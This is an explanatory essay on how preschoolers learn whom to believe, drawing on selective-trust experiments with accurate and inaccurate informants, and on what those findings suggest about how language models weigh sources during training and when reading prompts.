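# How children learn whom to believe, and what this suggests for source weighting in language models

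## What does it mean to weigh a source, for a child and for a language model?

Selective trust is a preference for learning from some informants over others because of what the learner knows about them. Psychologists have studied it mostly in children between three and six, and most often with one simple task. A child sees an unfamiliar object, which one adult calls a "dax" and another calls a "toma" (invented words taken from *Selective Trust in Preschoolers*, a review of 45 articles from 2008 to 2018). Nothing about the object favours either word, so the child can only go by who said it and how well each adult named other things a few minutes earlier.

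Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem. For example, one document might give a little-known architect's birthplace as Lyon and another as Geneva, with nothing in either sentence to show which is right. A person who noticed that Lyon came from a city archive and Geneva from an anonymous forum post would lean towards Lyon, without being sure. A model might do the same, or it might settle on whichever city appeared more often in the text it was trained on.

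### Testimony, records and weight

A claim is *testimony* when someone accepts or rejects it on another's word, without checking it directly. Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine came this way. The *informant*, or source, can be a person, a newspaper, a website or another model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* introduces the problem of trust with two people who each report that your favourite team won last night. One is a friend you know to be a highly reliable sports reporter, and the other is a stranger.

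You have seen the friend's *record*, meaning her past right and wrong statements, but none of the stranger's. The record is evidence about her *reliability*, which is how often her statements in a given domain are true. People tend to be very good at reporting which music they like and much worse at reporting political facts, so a single figure for how truthful somebody is can mislead. The same is true of websites. Drugs.com, which Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) mention in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, is more reliable about medicines than about films.

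A listener judging the stranger has to fall back on a *reliability prior*, which is how reliable she takes a source to be before seeing any of its record. Philosophers disagree about what this prior should be. Reductionists, whose view goes back at least to David Hume, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that those reasons cannot themselves rest on testimony. Non-reductionists, following Thomas Reid, hold that she may believe what people tell her unless something counts against it. Young children are a difficult case for reductionists, because a three-year-old has not lived long enough to check many of her parents' statements and yet seems entitled to believe them. The dispute is about justification, but the prior also matters in practice, since a learner who starts with near-complete trust may respond quite differently to the same four mistakes than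 one who starts with none.

*Source weighting* means letting a claim change one's beliefs more or less according to where it comes from. Probability theory gives this a precise form. Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, and a source picks the right one with probability *r*. When it is wrong, it is equally likely to name any of the others. By Bayes' rule, hearing the source name an answer should multiply the odds of that answer, against any one rival, by

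r(k − 1) / (1 − r).

Suppose a question has four possible answers and a source's errors are spread evenly among the wrong ones. If the source is right 70% of the time, the answer it gives becomes 7 times as likely relative to each alternative. If it is right 25% of the time, it does no better than guessing, and its answer should change nothing. Below 25%, its choice of an answer is evidence against that answer. An ideal learner therefore weighs each source by its accuracy rather than simply sorting sources into good and bad, and can learn even from a source that does worse than chance.

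Experiments rarely measure this factor directly. A child's answer is a choice between two words, so psychologists count how often children pick the word of the more accurate adult. With models, researchers can often measure how far an answer moves. Ashkinaze and colleagues, for example, ask a model for a number, tell it that a named news outlet gave a different number, and record the change. Counting choices doesn't measure how much more a child trusts one adult than the other, because a child who picks the accurate adult's word every time may still think the other adult only slightly less reliable.

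### Learning in training and reading a prompt

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its *parameters*, often billions of adjustable numbers. Developers cut text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and feed the model a stretch of them. The model returns a probability for every token that could come next. If the text runs "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the next token is "Paris", the training algorithm compares the model's prediction with "Paris" and shifts the parameters very slightly in the direction that would have made "Paris" more probable. It then repeats this across the whole collection of documents. As a formula, training searches for the parameters θ that make the sum

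Σ log P(x; θ)

as large as possible, where the sum runs over all the documents x.

*Pretraining* is the main round of this training, on very large amounts of text. *Fine-tuning* is later training on a smaller, chosen set, which developers use, among other things, to turn a predictor of text into an assistant that answers questions. Developers can remove bad documents before training. But nothing in the sum above refers to who wrote a document or whether it is true, so a false sentence about the architect changes the parameters by the same rule as a true one.

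A model does not necessarily believe everything it has learned to predict. It can get good at imitating a flat-earth forum and still tell a user that the Earth is round. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) defines *internalising* a statement as treating it as true when answering related questions. A model that had internalised "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" would tell someone who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome. In the paper's experiments, models learned to predict statements from a reliable and an unreliable source about equally well, but internalised them to different degrees.

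A model that learns from text alone has only testimony to judge reliability by. It can compare the archive with the forum, and both with a third document, but it cannot look at a birth certificate. Critics of reductionism describe the same problem for people. To check Alice I rely on Bill, to check Bill I rely on Carly, and eventually I need Alice again. The model can learn whether a source's statements agree with other text, in the sense that they help to predict it. Agreement and truth usually go together, but a popular myth also agrees with many documents. The child in the naming task seems better off because she can see the ball that an adult has just called a chair, though she still had to learn the word "ball" from somebody.

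Reading a *prompt*, the text that a user or program gives the model with a request, is a different process. The model computes intermediate results from the prompt's tokens and uses them to choose its next words. Its parameters stay fixed throughout, so the next user gets the same ones. (Some chatbots save notes between conversations, but they give these back to the model as prompt text.) Researchers say that a model uses information from the prompt *in context*. An answer usually draws on both the prompt and the parameters. For example, *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang and Nichani, 2026) studies tasks in which the prompt only indicates which of the model's stored facts are wanted.

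The same information can affect a language model differently depending on whether it appears in the prompt or in training. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) gave models matched information in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and found that overall they generalised more flexibly from the prompt. A model that uses a source's record well when it is in the prompt may therefore fail to learn anything similar from the same record in training, so researchers have to test the two separately.

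### Where a model can weigh a source

The example of the architect's birthplace shows where weighting could happen. Suppose the archive page and the forum post are both in the training data. If the model weighs sources *during training*, the archive page changes its later answers more than the forum post does, and the model replies "Lyon" months afterwards with neither document in its prompt. This requires the text to carry some sign of its origin, such as a web address or a recognisable style, and earlier training must have taught the model to respond to that sign. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call the effect implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training has changed how strongly the model learns from later text.

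Suppose instead that a user pastes in a list of the archive's and the forum's earlier claims, each marked right or wrong, and then the two birthplaces. The model has to weigh the sources *from a record in the prompt*. This is the closest case to the children's task. For example, in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) shows models a log of twenty weekly river forecasts by two invented villagers, one of whom was right 18 times and the other 10 times.

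Often, though, the prompt contains no list. It names a news agency and a Reddit user, and the model has only the *reliability priors* it already holds. These also came from training, so they are not a wholly separate source of trust, but their evidence arrived earlier and is hard to inspect. These priors also complicate experiments. To measure the effect of a record, a researcher has to choose informants for whom the model's priors are as weak as possible, which is why Guan's villagers are fictional. Child psychologists do much the same when they show children two women on video and refer to them by the colours of their shirts.

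The claims need similar care, because a child has no opinion about what a "dax" is, but a model very likely has a famous architect's birthplace stored already. The prompt may then disagree with the stored answer, which researchers call a *knowledge conflict*. If the model sticks to its stored answer, that may reflect its confidence in the fact rather than anything about the source.

A child's learning about a source does not exactly match either a language model's training or its reading of a prompt. Corriveau and Harris (2009), in *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant*, found that three- and four-year-olds still preferred the more accurate of two informants a week after seeing each one's record of accuracy. What a child learns in a short session evidently goes into longer-term memory. A model that reads the same record in a prompt retains none of it once the conversation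 ends, and a model that sees the record in training sees it as a few documents among a great many.

### Noticing, discounting and remembering

"Knowing whom to trust" involves three abilities: noticing that a source is poor, giving its claims less weight, and remembering later which source a belief came from. Corriveau and Harris asked children separate questions about the first two. To test whether a child had noticed the poorer source, they asked which of the two women was better at saying the names of things. To test whether the child acted on this, they asked which woman the child would like to ask about a new object and, after both had answered, what the child thought it was called.

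Children who notice that a source is unreliable also seem to discount what it says. *Trust in Testimony* (Koenig, Clément and Harris, 2004) reported that children who consistently identified the reliable or unreliable informant went on to trust selectively, while the others trusted indiscriminately. In models the link is looser. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate news outlets before seeing their claims, the ratings agreed moderately with an outside measure of reliability, with a rank correlation of 0.41 (1 is an exact match and 0 is no relationship). The models also did not fully act on their own ratings. The correlation between how highly they rated an outlet and how far they then moved towards its claim was 0.46. A model can therefore go wrong by misjudging a source, or by judging it correctly and then not using that judgement.

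Telling a model that a source is bad does not close the gap. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models moved substantially towards an answer attributed to a predictor that, according to the prompt, was right 25% of the time, which is chance on those questions. They did so even when the stated figure was 0%. By the formula above, they should not have moved at all at 25%, and should have moved away from the answer at 0%. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models writing summaries were told to ignore an unreliable source, but none kept its material out entirely.

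Of the three abilities, remembering where a belief came from is the hardest for young children. Matsui and colleagues (2006) describe a 1991 experiment in which preschoolers found out what object was in a tunnel by feeling it, seeing it or being told. Three-year-olds could say what the object was but generally could not explain how they knew. Similarly, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) point out in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that language models often cannot identify the sources of what they learned in pretraining, and that standard pretraining includes nothing to link a fact to the document it came from.

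Models do somewhat better with material in the current conversation, although how they do it is not obvious. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had four models answer a question with a document available. They then removed or replaced the document in the models' internal working memory and asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. The reply never changed. It depended on traces the models had left while answering, not on rereading the document. The experiment covered simple factual questions and does not show that such replies are accurate in general.

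A learner who weighed a claim properly when she heard it may not need to remember its source to believe it to the right degree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that their models internalised the reliable source's statements more, although in the standard version of the experiment a simple classifier reading the models' internal activity could not tell which source a given statement had come from. But the learner does need to remember the source to make some later corrections. If she discovers that the architect was born in Lyon, she can lower her trust in the forum only if she remembers reading there that he was born in Geneva. If the archive turns out to have forged its registers, she can recheck what she learned from it only if she knows which beliefs those were.

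### Why a few examples matter

The comparison between children and models depends on whether a language model, like a preschooler, learns less from a source's later claims after the source has made a few visible errors. If so, does this happen during training, within a prompt, or only when the model already had an estimate of the source's reliability?

Learning from only a few examples is the hard part. In Corriveau and Harris's experiments, one woman named four familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly, and this was enough to shift children's choices toward the accurate woman. Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on roughly a thousand statements from each source, together with questions that confirmed or contradicted the statements. That number was part of the experiment's design, not an estimate of the minimum. Still, the gap between four and a thousand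 is large enough to matter in practice. A major newspaper appears in training text often enough for a model to learn a good deal about it. But a new website or a local official may have made only a handful of claims that other data confirms or refutes, and a model that needs a thousand examples will never learn how reliable they are.

A four-year-old who hears a speaker give four wrong labels also draws on years of listening to people, from which she has presumably learned that some people know more than others. Without some such expectation, she would have little reason to treat the errors as evidence of the speaker's reliability rather than a temporary lapse. A model that reads four errors in a prompt likewise draws on what it learned in pretraining. A fair comparison would therefore measure how much evidence each needs about a particular informant, given what it has already learned about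 informants in general.

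## How few mistakes does it take before a child stops trusting an informant?

Four wrong names are enough to make most four-year-olds stop trusting an adult, provided that another adult gets the same four right. Three-year-olds also respond to this contrast, but less reliably, and they show no clear preference if the better adult also makes a mistake. When there is only one adult, a single wrong answer can be enough to make children of four and over lose trust, and two right answers can then restore it. Each result depends on the details of the task used.

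### The two-informant task

Most of the evidence comes from a task with two informants. In the version that Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) used in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, a child watches short films of two women who look alike and are about the same age, one in a pink shirt and the other in a yellow one. A man puts a familiar object, such as a brush, on a table and asks each woman what it is called. One says it's a brush and the other says it's a plate. The experimenter pauses the film, repeats both names and asks the child what she thinks the object is called. Nearly all children answer correctly, which matters because an error can only lower the child's trust in the woman if the child notices it.

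The same thing happens with a spoon, a bottle and a doll. The child has now heard four names from each woman, and those four are her entire record. The experimenter then asks which of the two was not very good at answering the questions.

In the second part, the man brings out four objects that few preschoolers can name, such as a rubber squeegee or a toilet flapper. Before each film, the experimenter shows a photograph of the object and asks which woman the child would like to ask about it (the *ask* question). In the film, one woman calls the object a "toma" and the other a "gobi", and the experimenter then asks the child which it is (the *endorse* question). A child who ignored the women's records should choose each woman about half the time, so researchers compare the children's choices with 50%, or chance.

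The first studies disagreed about three-year-olds. *Trust in Testimony* reported that some three-year-olds, as well as four-year-olds, trusted the more accurate informant. Koenig and Harris (2005), in *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers*, then compared the two ages in three experiments with 119 preschoolers. In the first, one informant named three familiar objects correctly and the other named them wrongly. Four-year-olds predicted which informant would be right, asked her about new objects and accepted her names for them. Three-year-olds did none of this. In the second experiment, the poorer informant said she did not know the names instead of getting them wrong, and both ages preferred the informant who knew. The third experiment extended the result from words to nonverbal information.

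Pasquini and her colleagues suspected that the three-year-olds, who had responded to ignorance but not to mistakes, had found the two women hard to tell apart. They therefore referred to each woman by the colour of her shirt, kept her in the same seat, and had her name four familiar objects instead of the three in Koenig and Harris's study. With these changes, three-year-olds did prefer the woman who was always right over the woman who was always wrong. Because all three changes were made at once, it is unclear whether the fourth mistake was needed or whether three would have been enough once the children could keep track of who was who.

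### When the better adult also makes mistakes

People outside the laboratory are rarely right or wrong every time, so Pasquini and her colleagues varied how often their informants were right. In their first experiment, 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds from a child-care centre in Buffalo, New York, each saw three pairs of women. The women in one pair were right 100% and 0% of the time, those in another 100% and 25%, and those in the third 75% and 0%. A second experiment, with 57 children from around Cambridge, Massachusetts, repeated the pairing of 75% with 0% and added one of 75% with 25%.

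The pairs distinguish between simple rules a child might follow. A child who trusts anyone who has ever been right should have no preference between a woman who is right 100% of the time and one who is right 25% of the time, since both have been right at least once. A child who distrusts anyone who has ever been wrong should have no preference between 75% and 0%. A child who keeps some kind of count should prefer the more accurate woman in every pair. The table shows how often the children chose the more accurate woman.

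| Records of the two women | Age 3: asked her | Age 3: accepted her name | Age 4: asked her | Age 4: accepted her name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% v 0% | 70% | 67% | 84% | 88% |
| 100% v 25% | 65% | 68% | 79% | 80% |
| 75% v 0%, first experiment | 61% | 50% | 85% | 80% |
| 75% v 0%, second experiment | 58% | 55% | 72% | 69% |
| 75% v 25% | 49% | 51% | 53% | 62% |

Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate woman in every pair, with one exception. When the two women had been right 75% and 25% of the time, the children accepted the more accurate woman's names more often than chance but did not choose to ask her more often than chance. They can apparently only just tell one mistake from three.

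The three-year-olds were selective only when one of the two women had made no mistakes. When the better woman had made even one, their choices did not differ reliably from guessing. In the abstract, Pasquini and her colleagues go further and conclude that three-year-olds "mistrust informants who make a single error". The idea is that a three-year-old starts by trusting everybody and moves a person into the untrustworthy group at the first mistake. With records of 75% and 0%, both women would end up in that group, and the child would have no reason to choose between them. When asked which woman was not very good, some of the three-year-olds did object that neither of them was.

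Other results in the same paper fit this account badly. In the second experiment, the researchers asked the children to rate each woman separately as good or not very good at answering. Three-year-olds called the woman with one mistake good about 70% of the time when she appeared beside a woman with three, and about 59% of the time beside a woman with four. Children who had stopped trusting her after one mistake are unlikely to have rated her that way. With the 75% and 25% records, three-year-olds also did better than chance at judging how good the two women were, which the researchers said their theory could not explain. The groups were also small. Three-year-olds asked the better woman 65% of the time in a condition that counted as success and 61% of the time in one that counted as failure. Their average over all the questions did differ between those conditions, so there is something to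 explain, but a child with no preference between the women doesn't necessarily distrust both. She might also choose at random because she trusts both, or because she has forgotten which one called the ball a cookie.

An experiment with a quite different task points to a similar age difference. In *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration*, Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) had informants recommend one of two blocks for making a machine play music, but the machine responded better to the other block. They then compared the children's choices with the predictions of several mathematical models. A model that tracks an informant's past accuracy described the four-year-olds well, but the three-year-olds showed only limited evidence of tracking it.

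Pasquini and her colleagues proposed that four-year-olds keep a simple tally, in which each woman starts at zero and loses a point per mistake. Records of 100% and 0% then differ by four points, 75% and 0% by three, and 75% and 25% by only two, which fits the weak preference in the last case. But a child who worked out the *proportion* of wrong answers would behave in much the same way, because every woman in these films named four objects. To tell which method children use, researchers need informants who have answered different numbers of questions.

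### One adult and one mistake

In *Preschoolers continually adjust their epistemic trust based on an informant's ongoing accuracy*, Ronfard and Lane tested this with a single informant and 120 children aged four to seven. The children played four rounds of a game in which a sticker was hidden in one of two cups. In each round, a woman called Tracy looked into both cups on film and said which one held the sticker. The child chose a cup, and then the film showed what was in both. Tracy was right in three rounds and wrong in either the first, second or third, depending on the child. This let the researchers see how many children followed her advice after each possible record. The percentages below are calculated from the odds they report.

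| Tracy's record so far | Children who followed her next claim |
|---|---|
| No claims yet | 68% |
| 1 right out of 1 | 79% |
| 2 right out of 2 | 90% |
| 0 right out of 1 | 26% |
| 1 right out of 2 | 49% |
| 2 right out of 3 | 74% |

The children began by trusting Tracy, a stranger, about two times in three. One wrong claim at the start cut this to about one in four, well below chance, so most of these children were picking the cup she had not named. One right answer brought them back to an even split, and after two they trusted her about as much as at the beginning.

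Ronfard and Lane favour the explanation that children use the whole record, right answers as well as wrong ones. The number of mistakes alone cannot explain the results, because Tracy had made exactly one mistake in each of the last three rows, yet the share of children who followed her nearly tripled from the first of these rows to the last. The proportion of wrong answers does not explain everything either, because it was zero in the first three rows, yet children trusted her significantly more after two right answers than before she had said anything.

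It also means that there is no single number of mistakes after which children stop trusting an informant. Among the children for whom Tracy was wrong in the third round, 90% had followed her in that round and 86% followed her in the next. A mistake that would have lost her most of the children's trust in the first round lost her almost none after two correct claims. Whether Tracy apologised for the mistake made no detectable difference to whether the children followed her.

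The game differs from the naming task in ways that may matter. The children found out the truth by looking into the cups, so they did not have to know it beforehand. They also won a point for each sticker, so they had something to lose by following bad advice. Their average age was over five and a half, and most were older than the children in the naming studies.

### How long the preference lasts

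In the study mentioned in the previous section, Corriveau and Harris found that children's preference for the more accurate woman weakened a little over a week but stayed clearly above chance. They showed children the usual four familiar objects, then returned with new objects but no new information about either woman. In their first experiment, the 20 three-year-olds chose correctly 79% of the time straight away, 73% a day later and 68% after a week. The 24 four-year-olds went from 88% to 80% to 78%. These figures combine the ask and endorse questions with questions about which woman was better.

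Asking children several times which woman was better may have helped them remember. Corriveau and Harris therefore saved that question for the very end of a second experiment. Both age groups still preferred the accurate woman after four days or a week, so the children had formed a lasting impression of her without being prompted.

Preschoolers can also discount what they have already learned from a speaker who later proves inaccurate, as Luchkina, Corriveau and Sobel (2020) found in *I Don't Believe What You Said Before*. For example, a child may doubt a new word if the person who taught it later starts calling spoons ducks.

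### The results taken together

Most of these experiments tested a few dozen children, so pooled figures are more trustworthy than the result of any one experiment. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) combined 88 experiments from 51 studies of children aged three to six. Children showed a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant, and four-year-olds were more likely than three-year-olds to accept what that informant said.

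*Children's Selective Trust*, a 2019 Chinese review by Tong, Wang and Li, gives median effect sizes for studies of past accuracy. For this task, the effect size *d* can be read as the difference between the children's average score and chance, divided by how much individual children's scores vary. For three-year-olds, the median was 0.60 on the ask question and 0.61 on the endorse question. For four-year-olds, it was 0.80 and 0.96. When the accurate informant also had some social disadvantage, the medians fell to about zero or slightly below.

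The three-year-olds in Pasquini's experiment accepted the perfect informant's name 67% of the time, an effect size (*d*) of about 0.63, which is typical for their age. That is large by the standards of psychology, but in one trial out of three these children still believed a woman who had called a spoon a duck. Effects like this describe a group's tendency, and individual three-year-olds may behave differently. The medians may also be somewhat too high, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

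### Infants and two-year-olds

Younger children cannot answer questions about whom they would rather ask, so researchers watch where they look, what they copy and which words they learn. *The development of social learning* (Ishikawa and Itakura, 2024) describes an experiment in which eight-month-olds saw faces turn towards one of several boxes just before an animal appeared in a box. One face always looked at the right box, and another did so in only one trial in four. The infants looked longer at the places the reliable face had indicated. In another experiment, infants of 14 to 16 months watched an adult look delighted while peering into a container. They were more likely to follow that adult's gaze later if the container turned out to hold a toy than if it was empty.

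It is debatable whether this is selective trust in the full sense, because an infant may only have learned that one face predicts an event better than another. The word-learning experiments with two-year-olds come closer. Henderson, Graham and Schell (2015), in *24-Month-Olds' Selective Learning Is Not an All-or-None Phenomenon*, tested 72 toddlers in three groups of 24. For one group, the experimenter talked about a spoon, a cup and a car in the normal way. For another, she called them a brush, a phone and a ball, repeating each wrong name three times. For the third, she used the objects oddly, for example brushing her hair with the spoon. She then introduced a new object as a "fep", and later, when the toddler had two objects to choose from, she held out her hand and asked for the fep.

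Toddlers who had heard normal talk picked the right object more often than chance. Those who had heard the three wrong names did not, and they did significantly worse than the first group. Three mistakes were therefore enough for two-year-olds, though not for the three-year-olds in Koenig and Harris's experiment. The most likely reason is that the toddlers had only one speaker and did not have to remember which of two women had been wrong. This fits Pasquini's suspicion about the older children.

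Part of the difference in the toddler result may come from toddlers who lost interest in an adult who was talking nonsense, because a toddler who chose nothing got the same score as one who chose the wrong object. Henderson and her colleagues note that their result conflicts with an earlier study of how two-year-olds learn a first name for an object. Other research they review found that 24-month-olds do remember a new word from an inaccurate speaker, but only briefly, and do not expect a second speaker to use it.

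### A stranger at the nursery school

None of this shows that children use a person's record when something is at stake. Two sets of field experiments tested this by having an unfamiliar adult invite children to leave with them. In *Susceptibility to Being Lured Away by a Stranger*, researchers tested 240 children aged three to six on their school grounds. The stranger first told each child something the child knew to be true or false, then tried to lead the child to another place. Children were less willing to go with a woman if she had been wrong, and this effect grew with age. They were reluctant to go with a man whatever he had said.

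Mou, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tested the idea again with two strangers, a woman and a man, and 60 children for each. The stranger came into a classroom where the child was playing alone, claimed to know the child's parents and gave their names, either correctly or incorrectly. The stranger then offered the child a present that was waiting in a car outside.

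When the woman got the names right, 47% of the five- and six-year-olds left the room with her, but only one child did when she got them wrong. The names made no significant difference among three- and four-year-olds, of whom 69% left with the woman when she knew the names and 57% when she did not. With the man, four of the older children left when he got the names right and one when he got them wrong, a difference too small to rely on with about fifteen children in each group. More of the younger children left with him when he was wrong (11) than when he was right (7), but this is probably also due to chance in such small groups.

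The older children's behaviour suggests that the laboratory result carries over to a situation with real consequences. But the stranger's mistake was more informative than a mislabelled spoon. Someone who claims to know your mother and gets her name wrong has probably never met her, so a child could sensibly refuse without having judged how often the stranger is right. Many of the younger children would presumably have preferred the more accurate woman in a naming task, but four-year-olds who can tell which of two adults is the better guide do not seem to know from this when to refuse an adult altogether.

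### What a choice between two people cannot show

In the standard task, the child always hears an alternative to the bad informant's claim. If one woman calls an object a "toma" and another calls it a "gobi", the child can reject the name from the woman with the bad record and still have an answer. If only the bad informant is speaking, rejecting her claim leaves the child with no answer. Ronfard and Lane point out that the second situation is much more common in daily life, where children usually hear from one person at a time, often a parent or teacher they know well.

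Three-year-olds, by contrast, can keep trusting an informant who repeatedly misleads them. In Jaswal, Croft and colleagues' (2010) *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony*, an experimenter misled three-year-olds about where a sticker was. She told some children the wrong location and marked it with an arrow for others. All of them were fooled at first. The children who saw the arrow soon learned to look in the opposite place, while those who were told the location kept believing her. Mou and her colleagues cite research in which three-year-olds still followed an informant after eight misleading rounds. Ronfard and Lane's older children stopped trusting Tracy after one, but the experimenter had told them in advance that they were free to choose a different cup, which may have made it easier to disobey Tracy.

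A choice between two people also cannot show whether the child has come to trust one of them more or the other less. To separate these, Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009), in *Early tracking of informant accuracy and inaccuracy*, added a neutral informant, who drew attention to the familiar objects without naming them. Some of their 131 children saw her with an accurate informant, and others saw her with an inaccurate one. Four-year-olds preferred the accurate informant to the neutral one and the neutral one to the inaccurate one, so children that age seem to gain trust in people who give right answers and lose trust in people who give wrong ones.

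The task also doesn't show how children interpret the mistakes. Adults don't normally call a bottle an apple, so a child who hears one do it might think she is joking, lying or badly confused. Pasquini and her colleagues argue that children would have forgiven a joke within a week, so the lasting preference counts against that interpretation. This isn't decisive, because a child might sensibly avoid a known joker a week later too.

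The informants in these films differ in accuracy far more than most real ones do. Even in the closest pair, one woman was right 75% of the time and the other 25%, and four-year-olds accepted the name given by the more accurate woman only 62% of the time. Two teachers or two newspapers would differ by much less, over many more claims, most of which a child could not check.

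## What else do children take into account, and how far does their trust extend?

A child who meets a new informant has no record of that person's accuracy, so she relies on other signs. Preschoolers prefer a teacher they know to a stranger, a local accent to a foreign one, an adult to another child, and a speaker who sounds sure to one who hesitates. If the favoured person gets familiar facts wrong and the other gets them right, children mostly drop these preferences by the age of five, but three-year-olds often keep them.

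### Familiar teachers and familiar accents

In *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested 61 children aged three to five. They filmed two teachers, one from the child's own school and one the child did not know, giving different names and uses for unfamiliar objects. Each teacher was familiar to some children and a stranger to others, so one woman's appeal could not explain a general preference for the familiar teacher. The two women then named four familiar objects, as in the standard task. One of them got every name wrong, and for half the children this was their own teacher. Finally, the children chose between the two teachers again, this time for new objects.

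In *Accuracy Trumps Accent in Children's Endorsement of Object Labels*, Corriveau, Kinzler and Harris ran nearly the same experiment with accents, again with 61 English-speaking children aged three to five. Two bilingual women recorded every line twice, once with an American accent and once with a Spanish one, so that neither woman's looks nor voice could explain the result. The table shows how often children chose the familiar teacher or the native speaker, averaged over the ask and endorse questions.

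| Age | Familiar teacher, at first | After she was right | After she was wrong | Native speaker, at first | After she was right | After she was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 60% | 65% | 73% | 49% |
| 4 | 64% | 93% | 49% | 70% | 88% | 30% |
| 5 | 78% | 89% | 18% | 78% | 80% | 25% |

Five-year-olds switched their preference in both experiments. Four-year-olds switched in the accent experiment, but when their own teacher had been wrong, they had no preference between her and the stranger. Three-year-olds' preference for their own teacher barely weakened, and their drop from 65% to 49% for the native speaker was only a trend. Each figure in the "after" columns comes from about ten children, so only the large differences mean much.

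Four-year-olds' preference for a familiar teacher may have lasted longer than their preference for an accent because they have months of evidence that their teacher usually gets things right, while an accent is much weaker evidence. Corriveau and Harris considered the idea that children build up a "deep reservoir of trust" in people they know. But the five-year-olds presumably knew their teacher well too, and they turned away from her most decisively.

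The younger children also seem to have adjusted their memories to favour the teacher they knew. Just after she had got all four names wrong, three-year-olds correctly answered 67% of questions about who had been good at naming things. After four more objects, with no new evidence about either woman, this fell to 27%. Among four-year-olds it fell from 75% to 54%.

The accent result for four-year-olds also holds when speakers' accuracy is less extreme. In a second experiment by Corriveau and colleagues, with 72 four-year-olds, some speakers got three out of four names right and others only one. Children chose the more accurate woman 64% of the time when she had a foreign accent and 63% when both women had American accents, so the foreign accent did not make children less likely to choose her.

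In *Adults Don't Always Know Best*, Jaswal and Neely (2006) found that three- and four-year-olds initially trusted an adult more than a child, but preferred the child once the adult had made mistakes and the child had not.

However, children do not always prefer the more accurate informant. *Preschoolers show less trust in physically disabled or obese informants* reports that four- and five-year-olds preferred to learn facts and physical activities from people who were neither disabled nor obese. When the disabled or obese informant had been reliable and the other unreliable, the children showed no significant preference for either. This agrees with the pooled figures in the previous section, where the usual preference for the accurate informant fell to about zero if she also had a social disadvantage. Accuracy and social bias seem to work against each other, and the outcome depends on the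 strength of each and on the child's age.

### Sounding sure and saying more

Confidence might seem better evidence than an accent, because people often know when they are guessing. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) tested how four- and five-year-olds weigh confidence against accuracy. Half of the 96 children first heard two women talk about familiar animals. One was always right but hesitant. She shrugged, looked puzzled and said "I guess" before saying that whales live in the water. The other announced "Oh, I know!" and said that whales live in the ground. The women then made conflicting claims, each in the same manner as before, about animals the children did not know, such as a lanternfish. The other half of the children heard only these conflicting claims.

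When children had no record of past accuracy to go on, they sided with the confident woman 59% of the time, compared with 41% when they had heard her get four facts wrong. Most of this drop came from the older children. Those up to five years and one month old split evenly between the two women, while the rest sided with the confident one only 32% of the time. Some children could not say afterwards which woman had been right, but leaving them out made the age trend stronger, so forgetting does not explain the younger children's even split. They may not have known whether confidence or past accuracy was the better guide, or they may have known but found it hard to ignore her confidence.

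The children did not weigh these signs very heavily, though. They also favoured one of the two sets of answers regardless of who gave it, and this accidental preference predicted their choices somewhat better than whether they had heard the women's records.

A speaker's confidence is most useful to listeners when it varies with her knowledge. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues describe an earlier study with two witnesses to an accident, each of whom was right about one detail and wrong about another. The first witness was confident both times, while the second was confident when she was right and hesitant when she was wrong. When both later spoke confidently, adults believed the second witness, but five- and six-year-olds believed the first. Adults who had to do another mental task at the same time also believed the first.

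Children also judge a new speaker by how much she tells them. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, reported two studies of children aged about four to eleven. In the first, one animal puppet said things like "a dibleur is a dibleur", which is bound to be true and tells the child nothing. The other said things like "a dibleur is a bird". The word was invented, so the children could not know whether this was right, but 98 of 114 called the second puppet the better explainer. They also preferred to ask it about unfamiliar objects and to accept its names for them. These preferences were reliable on every measure by the age of five.

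This preference disappeared when the children could see that the puppet was wrong. A separate group of 110 children heard the puppets talk about familiar things, with one saying "a shoe is a shoe" and the other making claims such as "a bird is a shoe". These children preferred the puppet whose statements were obviously true.

A second study tested whether 159 children took a fuller answer as a sign of knowledge. They judged that someone who described dibleurs as birds with a very long yellow beak knew more than someone who just called them birds. Length alone does not explain this, because children also favoured the description with the long yellow beak over "birds with eyes and a beak", which is about as long but adds only what a child would assume of any bird.

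A more detailed claim has more ways to be false. If dibleurs turn out to have black beaks, the longer description is wrong, though the shorter one may still be right. Preferring the speaker who says more therefore makes sense only if people mostly go into detail about things they know. A child who relies on this preference has little protection against someone who makes up the details.

### Siding with the majority

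When people disagree, children can also go by what most of them say. Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris (2009) had three- and four-year-olds watch a group of adults show what an unfamiliar word meant by pointing to an object. All but one of the adults pointed to the same object, and the children sided with the majority. They later preferred to learn new words from a member of the majority rather than from the dissenter, although they had never found out who was right.

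The strength of a majority as evidence depends on how independent its members are, since three people who copied a fourth add little to what the fourth said. Their past reliability matters too, and older preschoolers seem to appreciate this. Hermes et al. (2018) cite research in which older preschoolers trusted a previously reliable dissenter over a previously unreliable majority.

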